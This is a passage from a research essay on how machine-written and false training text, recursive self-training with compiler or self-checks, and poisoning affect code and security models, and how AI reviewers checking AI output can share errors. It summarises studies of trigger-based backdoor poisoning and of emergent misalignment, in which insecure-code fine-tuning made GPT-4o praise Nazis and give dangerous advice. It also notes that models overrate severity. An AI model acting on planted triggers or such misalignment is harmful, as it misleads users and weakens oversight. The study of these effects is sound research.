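| Code Llama-7B, HumanEval+ | 0.287 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.159 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 0.294 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, MBPP+ | 0.582 | 0.082 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.071 |
| StarCoder2-3B, MBPP+ | 0.492 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Code Llama-7B, MBPP+ | 0.388 | 0.214 | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.175 | 0.148 |

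Every model ended well below its starting score, with or without a check. Qwen2.5-Coder initially solved 61 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems. After five rounds, it solved 7 with no check, 16 with the compile check and 20 with the good-or-bad self-check. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, its score fell from 24% to under 1% in all five regimes.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable recursive training needs verification from outside the model, but their scores give this little support. On HumanEval+, the good-or-bad self-check produced the best final score for three of the four models, and the compile check was best only for Code Llama. On MBPP+, using no check was best for StarCoder2 and Code Llama and had the highest average over the four models, 0.122 against 0.081 for the compile check.

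Many of these differences are probably due to chance. The researchers describe 200 attempts per problem, but each HumanEval+ score corresponds to a whole number of solved problems, which an average over 200 attempts would rarely produce. If the scores come from one attempt per problem, a gap of four problems between two checks means very little. The rankings also change from round to round. After round four, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 21 problems with no check and 14 with the good-or-bad self-check. After round five, it solved 7 and 20, respectively.

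In another test, the researchers reversed a random 5% of the outside check's decisions, and the model kept only 4% of its original HumanEval score, compared with 23% under the intact check. When they reversed 20% of the decisions, it kept 26%. The fall from 61 solved problems to 20 or fewer is much too large to be chance, but how the checks rank against each other could easily be.

### What the compiler tested

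For Qwen2.5-Coder in the fifth round, 33.4% of the programs selected without a check could run, compared with 89.8% of those that passed the compiler and 32.0% of those that passed the self-check. So the outside check changed what the model learned from. However, "could run" includes programs that stopped with an error. Of 500 programs from a model trained with the compiler check, Song and colleagues counted 89.4% as passing, but only 11.4% ran without an error, and the other 78% stopped because they needed a library that was not installed.

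None of this tests whether a program gives the right answer, which is the most important thing to check. A function that adds two numbers when it should multiply them still compiles. The compiler also rejected only about one in ten of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs in the last round, while the self-checks always rejected three in four. The experiment therefore compares a lenient outside check of syntax with a strict self-check of something vaguer.

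Much of the damage also came in the first round, before errors could build up over generations. Qwen2.5-Coder dropped in that round from 61 solved problems to 43 with no check, 20 with compiling and 23 with the good-or-bad self-check. The fine-tuning itself may have done some of the harm. In most runs the final error per token was around 0.05 or lower, so the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 95% or higher. They had either nearly memorised the 5,000 programs or learned from very repetitive ones. None of the regimes fine-tunes on 5,000 human-written programs in the same way, which would separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of machine-written data.

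The main comparison adds no fresh human data, so it is a closed cycle like the worst cases in earlier work on collapse. In a side experiment, the researchers kept the outside check but replaced 250 of each round's 5,000 programs with fresh verified examples. The model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% when the outside check was used without fresh examples and 36% when no check was used. The 5% share of fresh examples is far smaller than the human share of a web crawl, so this result doesn't show that fresh data don't help in general.

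### Why a uniform score filters nothing

Song and colleagues also prove a theorem about self-checks, and it is more useful than the comparison. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the model writes program *c*, and let *r*(*c*) be the probability that the check accepts it. The share of *c* in the next training set is then

*q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) *r*(*c*) / Σ *p*(*c*′) *r*(*c*′),

where the sum runs over all the programs the model might write. If the check gives everything the model writes the same score *k*, then *k* appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The probabilities *p* add up to one, so *q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*), and the next model trains on exactly what it would have seen without a check.

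Suppose a model writes three programs with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the third is broken. A check that accepts only the first two changes their shares of the training data to 62.5% and 37.5%. A check that gives all three the same score, whether 0.9 or 0.1, leaves the shares unchanged.

A self-check may drift towards giving every program the same score, because a model that has learned to write bad code may also have learned to approve of it. But the proof depends only on the scores being uniform, so it applies to outside checks too. An outside check that every program passes is just as useless, and a compiler that accepts nine programs in ten is not much better.

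Song and colleagues say that the good-or-bad check became this kind of rubber stamp, with its scores rising as correctness fell. Rising scores alone can't establish that, because the researchers always kept the top quarter of programs, so the check could still work if better programs ranked higher. The final HumanEval+ scores weakly suggest that they did.

A self-check can work as well as a good outside check if the two agree closely. Suppose their scores never differ by more than ε, and the outside check accepts at least a share *z* of what the model writes. The researchers prove that the two resulting training distributions differ by at most 2ε/(*z* − ε), on a scale where 0 means identical and 2 means no overlap. If ε is 0.05 and the outside check accepts half of the output, the bound is 0.22. If it accepts only a tenth, the bound is 2 and guarantees nothing. The same small errors in a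 self-check can therefore matter much more when the model writes mostly bad code.

### How good a check has to be

A check doesn't have to be perfect. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out the requirement for an idealised case with two possible answers to each question and unlimited generated data. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers are wrong, and a check keeps a share φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. Training on what remains gives a perfect model if *p* is below

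*p*\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and a model that is always wrong if *p* is above it. This is the point at which wrong answers start to outnumber right ones in the filtered data. Without a check, ψ equals φ and the limit is one half. With a check that keeps 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the limit is 90%, so even a very poor generator would do.

The formula suggests that compiling helped so little because wrong programs compile almost as often as right ones, so ψ is close to φ and the check is barely better than none. The exact limit doesn't carry over to real programs, which can be wrong in many different ways, but the ratio ψ/φ is still worth estimating for any filter.

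Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that predicts the eigenvalues of a matrix, which a computer can calculate exactly. They first trained it on 200,000 correct examples. A second model, trained on 10 million of the first model's unchecked answers, did worse despite having fifty times as much data. When they kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

When asked for 50 candidate answers per matrix, the model produced a right one for 60% of matrices, but it often failed to recognise it. The candidate it rated most likely was right for only 19% of matrices, slightly worse than if it had just given its first answer.

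Their second experiment had a different result. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a set of news articles with human summaries, and used it to summarise all the articles. They then trained on summaries selected in one of three ways. Selecting those closest to the human summaries worked best. Selecting those most predictable to Llama-2 itself also beat the original model. Selecting with Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as badly as selecting at random.

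Feng and colleagues attribute the self-check's success to the new articles, which contained information the model had not seen, and to the check's preference for examples that were easy to learn. Independence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful check. The check must be able to tell better items from worse ones among those this particular model writes, and the model that wrote better was not better at judging them.

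### Where repeated checking leads

These tests ran for one round. Yi and colleagues studied many rounds of training with a checker whose beliefs are slightly wrong. In their linear model, the checker accepts only examples that roughly fit its beliefs. They prove that the model's parameters move towards those beliefs. After *k* rounds, the squared distance between the two is at most ρ^(2*k*) times its starting value, where ρ is less than 1, plus a noise term that vanishes if the batches keep growing. A stricter checker speeds up this movement but doesn't change the endpoint.

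In a made-up example, the correct severity score for a type of flaw is 5.0, the model typically gives 4.5, and the checker's estimate is 6.0. If each training round halves the gap between the model's score and the checker's estimate, the model's scores become 5.25, 5.63 and 5.81, approaching 6.0. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first round and then grows towards 1.0, so a developer who evaluated only the first round would conclude that the method worked.

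Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that generates images of handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its own images that a second model rated most realistic. When the rating model had been trained on 60,000 real images, the generated images improved quickly and then levelled off close to the quality of a model trained on all 60,000. With weaker rating models, the gains stopped early or reversed, and with no rating model the digits degraded badly.

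The same researchers ran 15 rounds of recursive training with a small language model that wrote news summaries, keeping the one-eighth of the summaries that best matched human-written ones. The model's scores rose and then leveled off. Without the filter, they fluctuated around the starting level but did not collapse.

In both experiments, the improvement came from information in the check. The digit judge was trained on 120 times as many real images as the first generator, and the summary check used human summaries of every article. A compiler contains much less information about what a program should do.

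The number of examples in each round may also matter. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), a model trained on checked mathematical reasoning improved at first and then declined when every round used the same number of examples. Models whose training sets grew each round held up better, though some of them also declined after very long fine-tuning. Song and colleagues used 5,000 programs in every round, which could be another reason none of their checks prevented the fall.

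### Checked synthetic data that improved models

Some developers generate training data on purpose and test each item before using it. The closest example to security work is *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), partly a NIST project, in which AI agents planted vulnerabilities in 80 real open-source C and C++ projects and wrote an input to trigger each one. The researchers kept a planted flaw only if the altered program still passed the project's own tests, since a real vulnerability goes unnoticed in normal use, and if the triggering input worked on the altered program but failed on the original.

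Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 passed the checks. When an agent made a single pass without the tools for tracing data and retrying, 68% of its attempts compiled and passed the project's tests, but the agent could not trigger a flaw in any of them. A pipeline that checked only whether the code compiled would have accepted those attempts as vulnerabilities.

Lbath and colleagues then recorded models as they repaired the planted flaws and fine-tuned three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on only the recordings in which the repair passed the test, regardless of whether the model said it had succeeded. Scores on SEC-bench, a set of 150 real vulnerabilities to repair, rose for all six combinations of model and teacher (the model whose repairs were used for training). The largest Gemma rose from 58.0% to 72.7% when trained on repairs by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 74.0%, and to 64.7% (from 87 solved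 tasks to 97) when trained on its own successful repairs.

Part of the gain came from the middle-sized model testing its repairs more often. It had usually edited code without testing the result, but the share of tasks in which it made a repair and then tested it rose from 21% to 83%.

Training on a model's own output improved it here, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder got worse. The better check is a plausible reason, but Lbath and colleagues also trained a much larger model, for only one round, on tasks from human-written projects, and these differences could also explain the result. The size of the training set mattered too. After training on only 220 recordings, a quarter of the full set, the middle-sized model scored 3.6%, down from 8.7% before training. Running this test for five rounds would show whether checking correctness prevents the decline that checking syntax did not.

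Tests written by models are less reliable. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, had programmers examine model-written tests for 300 Python problems. Only 21% of the tests were both correct and complete, and 54% were correct but missed cases. Of the programs that failed the model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. Still, a model trained on programs that passed did 3 points better than one trained on programs that failed, with the same problems in both sets.

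Stricter checking did not always help. Requiring programs to pass two tests was 3 points better than requiring one, but three or four tests did worse because they removed a disproportionate number of the harder problems. Gureja and colleagues also let two other companies' models choose the best program without running any code, and this worked about as well as the more careful model-written tests. Those judges were separate from the model in training and were used for only one round, so the result is not evidence about a model that keeps grading itself.

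False statements about a program do the most damage when a model knows that program least. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) describes training a model on generated questions and answers about one codebase. Without filters, the data included invented uses of the codebase's functions, much like the SQLite advisories. Removing the filter on questions and answers lowered the share of problems solved by 7.0% and 16.1% on two codebases, and by about 2% on two others.

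### Which security claims a computer can check

The test that Lbath and colleagues used would also work on many real advisories. It is stronger than just running an exploit because it compares a vulnerable version with a safe one. The false React exploits would probably have failed it, because the deliberately exposed functions they relied on should work on the fixed version too. But many claims in security writing can't be tested this way.

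| Claim | What someone can run | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A given version contains a given function | A search of that version's source code | Nothing |
| An input makes the program misuse memory | The input, on the vulnerable and the fixed version | Whether an attack works in other setups |
| The new version fixes the flaw | The same input on the new version | Whether a slightly different input still works |
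| A detection rule recognises the attack | The rule, on recorded attacks and on normal traffic | Whether it catches a disguised attack |
| The flaw deserves a score of 9.8 | Tests of whether an attack needs a login or a click | Which setup is typical and how bad the damage is |
| The behaviour is a vulnerability | A demonstration of the behaviour | Whether the program's owners intended it |
| Attackers already use the flaw | Nothing, without records from real victims | Almost everything |
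| A particular group carried out an attack | Nothing that settles it | Almost everything |

Severity can be partly checked. Someone can test whether an attack needs a login, but the score also depends on which configuration counts as normal and how much harm the flaw does there. Red Hat gave two scores to the same nonexistent SQLite flaw, and no experiment could have shown which was right.

Attribution is harder to check, because analysts usually infer who was behind an attack from the tools, servers and working habits they find, and one group can copy another's. A developer who wants to filter generated text about attacks has little to compare it with except published reports, which may repeat one another's mistakes.

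Developers can use the published catalogue as the check, as one of the MiST experiments did with severity data. Yi and colleagues' argument implies that repeated training of this kind would bring a model closer to the catalogue, including its errors. This helps if the model starts out worse than the catalogue, but does harm on the records that nobody verified.

Developers could also train only on generated material they can test. This would exclude most false claims of the SQLite kind, but the collection would be unbalanced. Memory errors dominate the planted flaws in *CyberForge*, partly because tools detect them reliably, and only a handful are access-control flaws. Generated text about severity, attackers' motives or a maintainer's intentions would be missing, so the model would depend on human writing for those subjects. If developers included such text anyway, they would have to judge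 it by its source or by another model's assessment, and fluent false claims are hardest to catch on these subjects.

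## How false text and flawed code affect a model in a single training run

A single training run on ordinary web text can teach a model something false, whether a person or a machine wrote the text, and the model's general ability may stay the same. Model collapse, by contrast, happens when models train on their own output. It takes several generations and mostly removes information.

### How much false text it takes

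Suppose the training text contains two answers to a question, one true and one false, and a share *q* of the pages that answer it give the false one. If the model gives the false answer a probability of *p*, its average error on the question is

−(1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*) − *q* ln *p*,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. A well-trained model with no other information therefore repeats the false answer about as often as its corpus does. If two of 200 pages about the React flaw name the wrong fixed version, that is 1% of the time. If every page about a little-known audio library describes a flaw that doesn't exist, it is all of the time.

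False pages also do more harm when they agree with one another. Suppose ten pages answer a question and five of them are right. If the other five each make a different mistake, the right answer gets a probability of 50% and each mistake gets 10%, so a model that picks the most likely answer is correct. If the other five all copy one fabricated advisory, the right and wrong answers each get 50%.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training favours correct solutions even when wrong ones are equally common. The models learned from 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% share of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main test, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%,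 while smaller models showed no preference for it. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. In a further test with models of up to 3 billion parameters, making the pattern of errors learnable cut that share from 55% to 43%.

These are small models doing school mathematics, but the result suggests that training favors true statements only slightly, and mainly over errors with no pattern. Unrelated inventions by different chatbots may be like the random errors, while six articles that repeat the same false advisory are more like the consistent rule.

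Most security models are built from a model that has already learned a great deal. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested whether false text can replace such knowledge. They continued pretraining four Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest. The text ranged in style from encyclopaedia entries to forum posts, and a set share of it gave a plausible wrong answer.

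With 10% false text, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% with 50% false text and to over 55% with 90% or more. Another 25–35% of answers matched neither version. Among the rest, the share of false answers was roughly a tenth, two-fifths and four-fifths or more, respectively, fairly close to the share of false text, as the formula predicts.

The answers tended to stay the same for a long time and then flip suddenly. Scores on a truthfulness benchmark barely changed, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem. But commonsense reasoning got much worse, so the damage extended beyond the 52 facts.

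### New and obscure subjects

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the pretraining text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models made up more about concepts that appeared less often in their training data.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The minimum depends on the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 30% of the vulnerabilities in a corpus each appeared on only one page, a model that always answered would get roughly 30% or more of questions about vulnerability details that follow no pattern wrong, even if every page was accurate.

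A model is therefore most vulnerable to false text about a newly reported flaw in an obscure program, because the flaw has few sources and no older text contradicts a false one. But a single false page does limited harm, because a model poorly learns any claim it has seen only once, whether true or false. Without the page, the model might have made something up anyway, as ChatGPT did when Abdullah and colleagues gave it invented CVE numbers, so the page may just replace one wrong answer with another. A false record does more damage if many pages repeat it, or if a developer multiplies it, as MiST's rewriting would.

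In *Layer of Truth*, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which seems to contradict this. But the experiment used the same share of false text for every fact, which is not the case on the web. The result is evidence that specialised facts are no easier to shift when that share is equal. It provides little evidence about what happens when nobody has published the true version.

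*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested deliberate attacks in which planted documents made a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared. Nearly the same number of documents worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times more clean text than the smallest. This is probably because the clean text didn't contain the trigger. A fabricated link between a function and a flaw may not appear anywhere else in a corpus either, so the share of low-quality text is a poor guide to whether a model will learn a particular false claim.

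*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) reports that a model that learns one new fact may also apply it in unrelated contexts. The researchers measured this with 1,320 texts and could predict the size of the effect from how probable the key words were before training. Their remedies reduced the effect by 50–95%, and the model still learned the fact.

### False medical text

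The closest experiment on false professional knowledge comes from medicine, though it studied data poisoning, not careless publishing. Alber and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, where the team works, the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used public training dataset, by inserting AI-written medical misinformation. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm from a model's answers.

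The most popular open-source medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. Errors on a few topics can have little effect on a benchmark score. For example, if 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions concern the poisoned topics, a model that gets all 20 wrong loses only two percentage points. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review, concludes that developers should not use benchmark scores alone as their main evidence of safety.

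NYU Langone also writes that the team injected the misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. This is probably a mistake, since outsiders can't change the data a company has already used to train its model.

The 0.001% share in the medical experiment is one part in 100,000. In MiST's training text, the average record, once rewritten, makes up about one part in 440,000. Five fabricated records would therefore exceed the share in the medical experiment, and the 54 fabricated advisories of July 2026 would be about twelve times that share.

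That comparison probably makes the advisories look more dangerous than they are. Alber and colleagues planted deliberately harmful text on chosen medical topics, so its effects could add up. The advisories made separate claims about individual functions, and a model that learned one would usually be wrong only about that function. The medical experiment is good evidence that a small amount of false text can matter and that general tests can miss it, but it does not give a threshold for security.

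### Junk posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied text that is worthless but not necessarily false. They continued the pretraining of four models on Twitter/X posts and defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts were short and very popular, while the control posts were long and had no likes, replies or reposts. For the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content, and those with superficial topics, exaggerated claims or clickbait counted as junk.

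Each model then went through the same short round of instruction training. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It was scored out of 100 on school science questions, which it answered step by step, and on tasks that require finding information in long texts.

| Junk share of the posts | Short and popular: science | Short and popular: long texts | Superficial: science | Superficial: long texts |
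|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Training on pure junk did a lot of damage, though the junk came to only about 1.2 million tokens. In over 70% of the science questions it got wrong, the model answered without working through the question first. But a 20% share of short, popular posts made almost no difference, and even an 80% share of superficial posts did no visible harm. The results for mixed data are the relevant ones because web corpora are mixtures.

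Neither definition depends on whether a post is true, and the posts had little to do with software. The more harmful posts were short, whereas machine-written vulnerability reports tend to run to hundreds of lines, so the reports probably wouldn't teach a model to answer too briefly. The nearest match in security is text that is accurate but empty, such as the suspect academic papers on ethical hacking. Those papers resemble the superficial posts, which did harm only when they weren't mixed with other text.

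### Insecure code

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) tested whether removing flawed code from the training data makes the code a model writes safer. They ran Bandit, a program that scans code for common security mistakes, on 113,811 Python functions from public GitHub projects. Bandit flagged 6,965 functions (6%), some of them wrongly. They then trained one copy of CodeT5, a small code model, on all the functions and another on only those Bandit hadn't flagged.

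Both models attempted five tasks that often lead to security mistakes. On three, both produced code that didn't work, so its security couldn't be judged. On one, both were correct and safe. They differed only on a database lookup. The model trained on everything pasted the username straight into the query, which allows SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands. The other model used placeholders, the standard protection. Both answers needed corrections before they would run.

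Xia and Alalfi call this weak evidence, and a difference on one of five tasks could easily be due to chance. CodeT5 had also learned from a large body of code before the experiment, so filtering the later training data could remove only part of what it had seen.

Adding flawed code had a much larger effect in one experiment. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on clean code mixed with different kinds of security material. Each copy then wrote code for tasks such as logins and database queries.

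| Material added to the clean code | Answers with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning at all | 16.7% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings not to use it | 76.7% |
| Prose that explains vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions in fiction and news | 23.3% |
| Extra secure code only | 10.0% |

The rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so each may be based on as few as 30 answers. If so, the effect of the vulnerable code is far too large to be chance, but the effect of the prose, ten bad answers against five, could be. This is still the closest of these experiments to a test with security text, but the prose was accurate, and Enkhbayar measured the code the model wrote, not its statements about vulnerabilities. None of the experiments described here trained a model on false advisories and then tested it with questions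 about the software they named.

The result for warnings matters for slop because curl wants to publish false reports together with the maintainers' rebuttals, and analyses like JFrog's repeat a false claim to refute it. In Enkhbayar's warning condition, every answer from the model included the "do not use" label, and most then gave the vulnerable code. A model trained on a rebutted advisory might likewise learn the advisory and the rebuttal together, which would be fine if it always produced both. A rebuttal that explains what the function really does may work better than a warning label because it contains more information.

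Recognising text as machine-written doesn't protect a model either. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated planted documents on many subjects as very likely synthetic, but training on them still changed its answers.

Commercial models also write insecure code, but the cause is harder to establish because outsiders can't change the training data. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that models consistently leave out a check when they write C code that reserves memory for many items. The code multiplies the number of items by their size, and if the result is too large for the computer to represent, the program reserves too little memory. Most C code on the internet lacks this check, and the researchers suspect that models learned from that code to omit it.

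Telling the models to guard against the overflow made no measurable difference on these tasks. Yet when the models reviewed their own vulnerable code, they identified 70 of 89 cases. This fits the suspicion that the models have learned about the flaw but have also learned to write code the common way. The researchers did not test this explanation by training a model on different code.

### Misbehaviour outside the code

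Flawed code can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to programming. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls. One model trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other trained on exactly the same insecure code, but the user's requests gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching a security class. Neither showed the broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggested that such a request explains the code without implying that whoever wrote it meant harm, so the model doesn't learn to act maliciously.

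The follow-up weakens the second control. When the researchers worded ordinary questions to resemble the teaching requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code gave almost none. For GPT-4o models trained on the teaching data, the rate was only 0.3%.

The original finding holds up for GPT-4o but not for most smaller models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with 240 prompts instead of the original eight. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of 12 models with downloadable weights did so in both training runs, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters each. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all four models became less aligned after training on insecure code. This is consistent with the pattern, since the two whose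 sizes are public have 235 and 397 billion parameters.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misbehaviour appeared late in fine-tuning. Stopping early avoided it while keeping, on average, 93% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that the misbehaviour results from training for too long and is avoidable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes why such narrow training affects behaviour so broadly as an open question.

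Unlike this training data, careless code on the web is mixed with a much larger amount of sound code. Dubiński and colleagues tested dilution by mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when the instructions asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code.

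They got a similar result for a DeepSeek model trained on bad security advice instead of code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which false advice on medicine and security caused more misalignment than insecure code did.

False security text can therefore affect more than a model's knowledge of security. However, these experiments fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant giving users harmful answers. Pretraining on web pages is a much longer process, and a page that describes a nonexistent bug does not show an assistant harming anyone. The experiments are a good reason to keep unchecked code and advice out of fine-tuning data, where even a small share can matter, but they are weak evidence about the effect of low-quality text in a general pretraining corpus.

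### Later training, filtering and retrieval

There is good evidence that training after pretraining helps correct insecure coding habits. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on completing code in ten risky situations and four programming languages. Fine-tuning on secure examples removed the most weaknesses, and did about 80% better on average than the best way of rewording the request. It eliminated SQL injection, but mistakes in checking user input were harder to remove, and some repairs introduced new ones.

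Further training on good data often only partly repairs a model. Xing and colleagues trained the junk-trained Llama model on 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but it still scored 17 points below the original model on the science questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but still gave them 0.41% of the time under the coding instructions.

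False facts are probably harder to correct than bad coding habits. A few thousand examples of safe database queries teach a model a rule that applies to every query. But correcting the claim that `jsonBlobEdit()` existed in SQLite 3.41.0 would require an example about that function, and the developer would have to know the claim was false.

Filtering the data before training avoids the need for correction, but only if the errors can be recognised. Bandit can find many insecure functions in minutes, while accuracy filters for prose are much weaker. Enkhbayar's model, trained only on secure code, produced slightly fewer vulnerabilities than the original model.

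A developer can also check a model's answers rather than its training data. Alber and colleagues compared answers with a database of established relationships between medical concepts, such as drugs and diseases, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. NYU Langone does not report a false-positive rate. The obvious equivalent in security is the CVE catalogue, which contains false records.

Retrieval, or looking up live pages, corrects a learned falsehood only if the model follows the rejection notice it finds instead of its memory. None of the experiments described here measured how often that happens, and earlier research is mixed. Krestnikov cites one study in which models relied on the evidence they were given and another in which they favoured whichever text was more formal and polished. A model with the second tendency would be more likely to follow a fluent false advisory than a maintainer's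 blunt forum post.

Jahromi and colleagues note that developers have to choose carefully which sources a retrieval system may read. An attacker can also hide instructions in retrieved pages, which is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data, according to the medical review. For a neglected library, the search may return only the false advisory the model learned from.

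## What degraded security knowledge would do to oversight

A model that has learned something false about a program will sometimes give wrong answers about it. This weakens oversight only if the wrong answers get past whoever is supposed to catch them. The argument that they would has four steps:

1. Models now sort vulnerability reports, score their severity, review code and propose patches.
2. People act on the results without redoing the work.
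3. The model that writes something and the model that checks it learned from much the same text, so they make some of the same mistakes.
4. When both make the same mistake they agree, and nobody looks further.

Low-quality synthetic content in training data matters only at the third step. The first two steps describe how people use models, and they would be true even if all training data were clean.

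### How much checking people have handed over

The use of AI for oversight is furthest along in code review. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that Copilot now has a subscription tier in which eight AI agents review the same code change and combine their findings. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) studies a large set of changes that an AI agent wrote and one or more AI tools reviewed.

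AI may also end up writing the analyses in vulnerability databases. In August 2026 NIST published 30 questions on how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), including how to build AI into its work (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). If models end up writing the NVD's analyses, a developer who uses those analyses as correct answers in training, as the MiST team did with severity data, would be training one model on another model's judgments.

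The evidence that people rely on AI output is mixed. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which readers preferred AI explanations for their clarity and structure even when the explanations were wrong. But GitHub's Security Lab has a researcher check every report from its AI audits (Zorz, 2026, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*). Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault that he would not yet trust AI to repair vulnerabilities in critical systems, though it might suit laboratories and test environments.

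Well-staffed organisations still check, but the risk is greater where no person makes a decision. Berger mentions companies whose software automatically opens a repair ticket when a severity score is high enough.

### How the telling of a bug inflates its score

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested how well models assign severity scores to 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. The vendor and the reporter had agreed on every answer in the CVSS questionnaire for each report. Eight models scored the reports under up to four kinds of instructions, for a total of 30 combinations of model and instructions.

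| Share of the 240 reports | Lowest of the 30 | Highest of the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Right severity level | 13.3% | 49.6% |
| Score too high | 45.4% | 91.0% |
| Score too low | 7.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong by two levels or more | 5.0% | 41.6% |

Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2% of the reports, about ten points below the best models. When the instructions included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Overrating minor flaws does more damage than random errors. Overrating every flaw equally would keep the repair queue in the same order, but these errors move minor flaws up among the serious ones.

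Feng and colleagues examined the models' reasons for four reports in depth and found three habits:

- Models treat possible damage as actual damage. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker could use this to plant a login key. The agreed answer for confidentiality was "none", because the flaw discloses no data. Every model that gave a usable rating chose "high".
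- They confuse the size of the damage with its spread. CVSS asks whether an attack crosses from one security authority into another. The standard's own example is a flaw in Microsoft Word that exposes all the system files, which does not count as crossing. All eight models said it did.
- They fill gaps with the worst case. Models often remarked that a report was incomplete and then raised the score.

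A single such mistake can change what a team does that day. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone overwrite files over the network, but has no other effect, scores 7.5. If a model wrongly adds a total loss of confidentiality, the score rises to 9.1, which is critical. Bounties usually grow with severity, so reporters have an incentive to write the claims that lead to this error, and chatbots write such claims fluently.

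One good objection is that the models are old. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were among the strongest tested, and the researchers postponed a full test of newer ones for lack of money. They did give Claude Opus 5.5 four reports, along with a Python interpreter and the CVSS standard. It got all the arithmetic right, which the older models had not. But one report concerned a site that let people change an account's email address without a password. Opus reasoned that an attacker could then take over the account, which the reporter never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. It scored the flaw 4.2 when a model had first rearranged the report to separate claims from observations.

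The second objection is that the right answers are uncertain. Huntr published a score of 8.1 for the email flaw, and the NVD published 3.5. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports, so an unknown part of the models' 50% error rate comes from disagreement among people.

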